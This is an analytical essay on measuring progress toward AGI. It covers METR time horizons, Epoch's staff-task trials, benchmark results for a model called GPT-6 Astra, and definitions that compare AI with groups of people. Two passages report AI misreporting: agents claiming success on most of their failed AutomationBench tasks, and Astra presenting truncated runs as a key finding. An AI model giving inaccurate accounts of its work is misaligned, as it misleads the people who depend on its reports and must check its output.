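METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of work by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

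$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *b* controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. The latest archived copy of METR's results page, from August 2026, predates the model's release, so it can't be used to confirm either number. Huxiu also describes these figures as the time Astra can work independently, which METR says is a misreading. A 12-hour horizon at 50% success means the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

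If the press figures are right, the length of task Astra can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. It is longer than a working day at 50% success but little more than an hour at 80%. Putting both figures into the formula gives a *b* of about 0.6, and the same curve then implies a horizon of 18 minutes at 90% success and 20 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because they would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

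The pass mark also affects how fast progress seems. *tdko's shortform* notes that METR's August 2025 result for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. By the press figures, Astra's horizon is five times as long as GPT-5's at 50% but less than three times as long at 80%. This comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks and statistics. METR generally finds very similar trends at the two pass marks.

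Neither mark is right for every purpose. A programmer who can run the code and ask for another attempt may be happy with a 50% success rate, but a company that uses an agent to pay its staff would find even 99% too low.

People fail at long tasks too, so a definition based on matching humans should arguably compare an AI's success rate with people's instead of using a fixed mark such as 50%. This comparison can produce an enormous horizon, as in the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, whose figure equals about 845,000 years. If an AI's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer, there may be no realistic task length at which people do better. The figure is absurd as a description of any machine, but the comparison behind it is closer to what "outperform humans" means than a 50% mark is.

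There is also little data on long tasks, so a figure of 12 hours is much less certain than it looks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimates for the rest. METR calls any result above 16 hours unreliable. Correcting one statistical mistake also cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

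Outside software, the time a task takes a person may not be the right measure of how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on its freelance projects and found that AI did no worse on those that had taken people longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR itself expects time horizons to vary enormously across all valuable work, so a single horizon for "most economically valuable work" might not mean much.

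### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It got one attempt and no human help. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

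The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. They add that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that can make a report worthless even if its code is sound and its charts are tidy.

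Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November with six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. At analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, though not the employee standard.

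The way Epoch chooses tasks partly explains why no model passed any. In October it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. The work of one small research group also can't represent the work of a whole economy. But Epoch's test has an advantage over the other three because the people who set the standard would have to use the work themselves.

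| Test | What counts as success | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | About 74% of comparisons | Top model in updated results |
| Remote Labor Index | The project is at least as good as a professional's | About 16% of projects | Fable 5 |
| METR time horizon | The work passes a fixed check | 12 hours at 50%, 70 minutes at 80% (press figures) | GPT-6 Astra |
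| Epoch staff tasks | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No tasks, though about 82% of requirements | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and dates differ. The gap between 74% and 16% still matters, because both tests count a tie with a professional as a success and the 16% belongs to a strong model from mid-2026. The gap most likely exists because a freelance project can require several linked files and hours in specialist software, while a GDPval task usually results in an ordinary office document.

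### Why a task score is not a job

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

Context is a large part of what such tasks leave out. An experienced employee knows which customer always pays late and why the team gave up on last year's plan. METR's human testers have no such knowledge, so a two-hour METR task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

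Real goals are also often unclear. METR's tasks have success criteria that a computer can check, and AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the same kind of work as a whole. Part of a job is finding out what the other person wants. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the task was to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Most employers would prefer to be asked, but nobody would have answered the question in Epoch's test, which allows no human help.

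Somebody also has to check the work, because agents often report success when they have failed, according to the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from the software company Zapier. AutomationBench tests agents on office workflows that span several applications. In one analysis, agents reported success in 72% of the failures of Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those of GPT-5.4 and 91% of those of Google's Gemini. These are older models, but Hong found a related problem in November's models, which preferred their own work to better work by people. An employer loses more from a failure reported as a success than from one the worker admits, but most scores don't distinguish between the two.

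Accountability is harder to test. When an accountant signs a tax return, the client knows whom to blame for a mistake, and the accountant can lose their licence. An AI agent has nothing comparable at stake, so the responsibility falls on whoever deployed it. Huxiu makes this point about the San Francisco shop that an AI ran at a loss, where people had to live with the consequences of the AI's decisions. No benchmark result could change this, because accountability depends on law and custom as well as ability.

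People who expect AI to master their tasks don't always expect to lose their jobs. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho tested AI on tasks from his own work. When asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, the agent made a mess of the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 50% chance of managing that whole task by mid-2028, but said that success at his tasks wouldn't mean he expected to be out of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) also distinguishes tasks from jobs. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but says this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

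### Redesigning the work

A good reply to all this is that whether AI can fill an existing job is the wrong question. Employers group tasks into jobs with human workers in mind, and they can regroup them. Epoch could hand over some of its chart-making without an AI that could do a designer's whole job. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, likewise expects people to pass some of their work to AI and spend the time on more valuable things, according to BusinessGhana.

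The time needed to check an AI's work limits how much time it can save. Suppose a person needs *H* hours for a task, checking the AI's attempt takes *C* hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If the person starts again after every failure, the average time is *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so trying the AI first saves time only if *C* is less than *pH*. With a success rate of 15.8% and a median freelance project of 11.5 hours, checking has to take less than about 1 hour 50 minutes. At a 50% success rate, it could take almost six hours. The formula underestimates the time saved when a person can repair a failed draft, and overestimates it when a mistake gets past the checker.

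People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test in which the freelancing platform Upwork gave AI agents 322 real jobs that people had already completed to the clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job. The article treats the human effort needed to finish the agents' work as a more useful finding than the number of jobs the agents completed.

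Employers can also choose which tasks to give an AI, so its average score is a poor guide to how much work a company could hand over. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was close to 50%, but a manager who learned which tasks it reliably completed could delegate those and keep the others.

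The early evidence on employment is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Huxiu also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Together, these findings could mean that companies are reorganising and need fewer beginners, but growing companies may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain the survey result.

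The reply is right that AI could change most paid work without ever passing Epoch's test. It is weaker as an argument that AI has met the Charter's criterion, because the Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems. If a company gets good results only because its staff choose the tasks, check the output and answer for the mistakes, then people and AI together have outperformed people working alone.

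### One worker at a time

These tests are closer to real work than the cognitive batteries, but they have the same unit of evaluation. One AI system gets one assignment, and graders compare the result with what one person did or should have done. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index barely changes this unit, since the system and its critic together still deliver a single freelancer's project.

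Speed hardly counts in GDPval either. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs AI benchmarks, found that GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The number of turns affects the cost, but the time taken to make a spreadsheet doesn't affect whether it is judged better than another.

METR excludes work that many people could share. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each take one. The rule suits a test of whether a single agent can keep track of a long and complicated problem. But dividing up work is much of what an organisation is for, and a group of agents that solved all thousand problems in an afternoon would still have a time horizon of one hour.

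## The parity criterion applied to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days both Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said AGI was here. Each was praising a single model, so most people took the claim to be about parity with a person. Several groups published scores for Astra that week, so the claim can be checked against multiple parity tests.

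### What Brockman and Huang said

At a briefing before the launch, Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition, and closed with the words quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

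Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Wu (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that "Astra is AGI" is a technical claim that people can check, while "we are in the AGI era" can be interpreted in many ways.

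Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. His post mentioned 100,000 of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI trained Astra on. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier version that put the number at 300,000. But Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* That was five months before Astra came out, so his standard for AGI, whatever he meant by it, didn't depend on Astra.

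OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, and its GDPval test is the one most relevant to that definition. TechRepublic noticed that GDPval was missing from the launch materials when the company's president announced the AGI era.

### Tests with results and tests without

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra against the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It did so because neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

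The oldest proposal on the list is Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Another, the Lovelace test, requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. For both, AGI Society cited evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra. The direct evidence on Astra came from recent benchmarks in mathematics, computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and from a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on various other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

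Some of the older tests require a body or a long period of ordinary life. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. In the robot student test, it enrols at a university and earns a degree. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports no results from a robot or from months of continuous study. Astra might do well on some of these tests with the right equipment, but in September nobody had evidence that it would.

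The scores that did exist varied a great deal from one kind of work to another.

| Test | What the AI has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
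| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows across several applications | 41.4% | 18.1% |

Wu concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked, but still fails often when a process is long and the goal is vague. The table is consistent with this conclusion but can't establish it. OpenAI published no human score for any of the four tests, so 41.4% could be better or worse than an ordinary office worker would score under the same conditions. The OSWorld figure also includes partial credit, so Astra may have finished fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. Astra improved most on AutomationBench, where it more than doubled its predecessor's score.

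Astra wasn't the best model at everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. It would be hard to argue that Astra's range of high scores makes it AGI but that Fable 5.1 isn't AGI.

OpenAI also changed five of the published numbers after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI attributed most such variation to ordinary noise of a few points. Noise of that size is a good reason not to rank models on small differences, but it can't explain the gap between 97.6% and 41.4%.

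### One model, two scores

Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 drew the most attention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the test measures learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan a way to win. The score depends on both whether the player succeeds and how many actions it uses, because a player that needs many more actions has learned less from each one.

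For comparison, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It excludes people who gave up, so it is somewhat better than a typical player's performance. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

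ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. The comparison with the human baseline used the Provider Adapter.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
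|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's scores of 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% in the standard harness come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The Next Web points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. On these games, retaining earlier work mattered more than thinking harder about the next move. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

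Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had printed that comparison, later explained that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score on the same harness, 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's.

For judging whether Astra has reached parity with a person, the adapter gives the closer comparison, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago and doesn't have to rely on written notes. Brockman takes a similar view of memory in general. He told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns inside the model or in a scratchpad. ARC Prize is stricter and expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard harness. It also needs that harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, so it now reports results from both the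 standard harness and the adapter.

The choice of harness may not matter when Astra is compared with the average human tester. TechRepublic reports that the average tester scored 48%. If that figure is right, Astra at maximum effort beat the average tester in both harnesses, and the dispute is only over whether it comes close to a perfect score.

Still, both numbers measure a model together with its harness, the software around it. Even the standard harness stores notes and feeds them back to the model. Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level. If a perfect score were enough for AGI, Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness would qualify too, although hardly anyone would call Opus 5 itself AGI.

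A parity test also depends on what tools the human players have. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

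### What a full score leaves open

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

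ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, and repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation's definition of AGI also covers any skill a human can learn, while the games test only one kind. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

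The scores of smaller models give another reason for caution. ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, consists of static puzzles instead of games. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on it, and Astra now scores 95.0%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the puzzles but only 2.55% on the games, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%. Weaker harnesses may explain part of the drop. Even so, if success on one test can predict so little about success on another by the same designers, a perfect score on the games can't be strong evidence that a model could manage a shop or look after a patient.

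Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that the next test, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on invention. Astra can work out the goal of a game someone else designed, but nobody has yet shown that it can decide which problems are worth working on.

### Arguments for yes and for no

The argument that Astra meets the parity criterion starts with the range of tasks it can do. Axios lists laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and filling in a draft tax return, all in the programs people use for that work. Astra also helped to improve a result about prime numbers. For over a decade, the best proof showed that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports a new bound of 186 with Astra's help. Very few people could contribute to that proof,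 and fewer still could also lay out the circuit board. Given this range and the speed at which Astra learned ARC Prize's games, it is hard to describe it as a narrow system.

The consultancy Forrester went further and called Astra AGI outright in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its criteria, published in August 2025, require software to learn new skills, collaborate and build tools. Forrester found that Astra clearly builds tools, barely qualifies as learning because it loses what it learned when the session ends, and is weakest at collaboration. Forrester sincerely tried to apply a standard set in advance, but the standard is low. Its first stage of AGI only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Most people would call that a capable assistant, and it is nearly the opposite of the "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's Charter.

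Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he was confident an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures rule out AGI only if a system must reach the pass mark on every ability.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support the claim. Her argument works well against Brockman and Huang, who offered no definition, and equally well against anyone who says Astra definitely isn't AGI.

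Results on ordinary work are harder to reconcile with the view that Astra meets the parity criterion. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Astra invented fewer facts and did better at long knowledge-work tasks, but got worse at banking support and at a set of tasks weighted by economic value. In Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work that November, even the updated GPT-6.2 Astra didn't meet the employee standard on any task.

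Two veterans of the field also said no when Musser asked them. Joscha Bach argued that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading, but most parity definitions don't consider how a system acquires its abilities. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint, taken literally, is close to a description of parity.

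### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, calling the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He pointed to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed that an AI's ability to do eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they describe the tasks as having three levels of difficulty.

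| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including its jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that software can check |

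More than one system can be used to complete the tasks, but ten separate specialists wouldn't count. A panel of judges will decide the bet. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if he does. Brundage and Marcus left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but later answered Huang with a list that includes Nobel-calibre discoveries. Part of this charge is wrong because Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks ten months before the 2025 definition and twenty months before Astra, and took them from proposals Marcus had made in 2023 and 2024.

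The rest of the charge is stronger, because an AI that does all six of the easier tasks still needs two of the hardest four to reach eight. If one of those is converting proofs, the other must be writing a prize-worthy book or screenplay or making a great discovery. Almost no one would pass, so failing the test can't show that a system falls short of an ordinary adult. Marcus and Brundage call eight successes strong evidence for generality, but they don't make them a requirement or say that failing would show this.

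Astra may be nearer to passing eight of the bet's tasks than the sceptics' tone suggests. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, though its games are simpler than commercial ones. Astra also turned the Navier–Stokes proof found by a different OpenAI model into a form that a computer could check, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus himself wrote that Astra looked pretty impressive, and he felt vindicated that it used the kind of symbolic models he had long recommended.

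Musser describes how AI researchers redrew the line between people and machines after computers mastered chess, then Go, then conversation. But he adds that the leading companies now try to erase that line. Huang, for example, said in 2024 that if AGI meant passing almost every exam designed for people, AI might achieve it within five years, according to Wu. By 2026 he was announcing AGI without referring to any exam.

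## Definitions that compare AI with groups of people

Nearly every test that researchers applied to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 measured a single system, and most compared it with individual people. But people do much of their hardest work in groups, and an AI company can run many copies of a model at once. Several writers have therefore proposed standards that compare AI with people by treating the people, the AI systems, or both as a group.

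### Experts with a time limit

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

| Time the experts get | Examples of what the AI has to do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects in images, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
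| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, blur an image |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, give a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper, develop an app |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write a new operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo confirmed in the discussion below his post that the AI may take any amount of time, and he deliberately set aside how many copies of it are running. An AI that took a week to beat what an expert does in an hour would still be a one-hour AGI. So *t* measures how much human effort a task takes, much as METR's time horizon does, and not the AI's speed. But a *t*-AGI has to do better than most experts, while METR's measure only requires passing a fixed check half the time.

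Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very hard for both people and language models. His scale is most useful if AI becomes able to do tasks of the same length at about the same time. One reader doubted this because tasks of the same length can differ in kind. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the designer spends the month developing concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI won't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected less of a spread than people would otherwise think. The Center for AI Safety's freelance projects count against his view, since AI did no worse on the longer ones.

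The same reader pointed out that an expert's one-second answer can draw on decades of work. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could give snap answers about string theory that no AI of 2023 could match. Ngo replied that such questions would have to be cherry-picked, since most human knowledge is on the internet. He thought that even on laser sensors in general, GPT-4 would probably know things the designer didn't.

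Ngo extends the idea to groups with the (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

The extension also raises the pass mark, from "most human experts" to "any group". A (1 hour, 1)-AGI would have to beat every person alive, while a one-hour AGI only has to beat most experts. Because a group can always leave a task to its best members, adding people never makes the standard easier. Genewein and colleagues similarly idealise their human group, taking it to mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. Real organisations are easier to beat because they lose time to bad management and unnecessary meetings.

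Ngo stops at one year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. His example of a longer project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is an odd choice because Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly alone. Even when a project can be divided this way, someone has to divide it and combine the parts.

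### Collective minds, organisations and a country of geniuses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described superintelligent groups in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence is "an intellect that is just like a human mind but faster". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence achieves superior performance "by aggregating large numbers of smaller intelligences", none of which has to be exceptional, but the group must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system. Companies and scientific communities are also collective intelligences in his sense, so an AI group would have to far outperform them to qualify.

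In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff five levels for tracking progress, the highest of which is "Organizations", defined as "AI that can do the work of an organization". Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes the internal document. "Chatbots" (level 1) have conversational language, "Reasoners" (level 2) have human-level problem-solving, "Agents" (level 3) can take actions, and "Innovators" (level 4) can aid in invention. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* adds that a Reasoner does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools, and that an Agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI said it was at level 1 and about to reach level 2, and called the scale a work in progress.

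OpenAI's description of level 5 is too vague to use as a test. OpenAI didn't specify what kind of organisation it meant, which could be a taxi firm or a drug company, how well the AI must do, or how much help it may get from people. The order of the levels is also doubtful. Many organisations, such as grocery shops, do their work without inventing anything or employing anyone with a doctorate, so AI might be able to run a shop, and so reach level 5 by that standard, before it reaches level 4.

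It also isn't clear where AGI belongs on the scale. Bloomberg described the levels as steps on the way to AGI, while Axios called them levels of AGI, which would make the ChatGPT of 2024 a level 1 AGI. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale didn't include the term AGI.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he defined in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and the internet, and can control laboratory equipment although it has no body. It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when a smart employee would. The computers that trained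 it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can do unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would.

This definition requires far more of the individual than the parity definitions based on an educated adult, but surprisingly little of the group. Amodei assumes that the copies can collaborate, but he doesn't name any organisation whose results they have to match. The number of copies also depends on the hardware, so the same model would fit the definition in a large data centre but not in a small one.

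### How much work a fleet could supply

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model around the clock for a 30-day month, and each works ten times as fast as a person. If a human worker-year is 2,000 hours, the labour they supply is

$$W = \frac{N \times s \times T}{H} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 720}{2{,}000} = 3{,}600{,}000 \text{ worker-years}$$

where *N* is the number of copies, *s* is their speed relative to a person, *T* is the number of hours in the month and *H* is the number of hours in a worker-year. More than a factor of four comes simply from working nights and weekends.

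In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his definition and imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. With those numbers, the formula gives 180 million worker-years in a month, roughly what the whole American labour force does in a year.

These numbers are so large that any organisation looks easy to beat. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If there are 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 worker-years, which the million copies would supply in two and a half days. That doesn't mean the copies could do a decade of a research field's work in that time.

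Much of that decade is spent waiting. Amodei himself stresses that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and that scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If a ten-year drug project includes four years of waiting for cell cultures, animals and patients, it would still take at least four years with unlimited labour. Other fields are short of data. Particle physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories, so another million physicists might not help much. Laws and habits also slow research, as the legal requirements on clinical trials do.

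Copies may also waste much of their labour by duplicating it. Every copy starts with the same knowledge and blind spots, so a thousand of them could spend a month on the same bad idea. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from variety. They say today's AI groups gain mostly by working in parallel, and that specialisation within them is often superficial. Some of the copies would also have to divide up the work, check it and combine the results.

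Finally, the company may not want to use all its computers to run AI workers. Chips running a million workers can't train the next model at the same time, and Genewein and colleagues expect that AI research could take a large share of future computing power.

So the fleet could replace at most 3.6 million worker-years of human labour, provided an hour of a copy's work is worth no more than an hour of an employee's. If a copy can prove a theorem that no employee could ever prove, no number of worker-years is equivalent. Ngo expects the main obstacle to be whether an AI can do a task at all, since one that can will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. The calculation is therefore more useful for work that people already know how to do, such as rewriting old software, than for invention.

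### A general group without a general member

Each AI in Amodei's country of geniuses is general on its own. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does not require this. It defines AGI as an AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. Under its patchwork hypothesis, the first AGI may be a group of agents with complementary skills, where none of the agents could perform all those tasks alone.

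Their example is a group of agents that can analyse a company's finances and write a report, although no single agent can do the analysis alone. One agent takes the assignment and asks another to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines everything into a summary.

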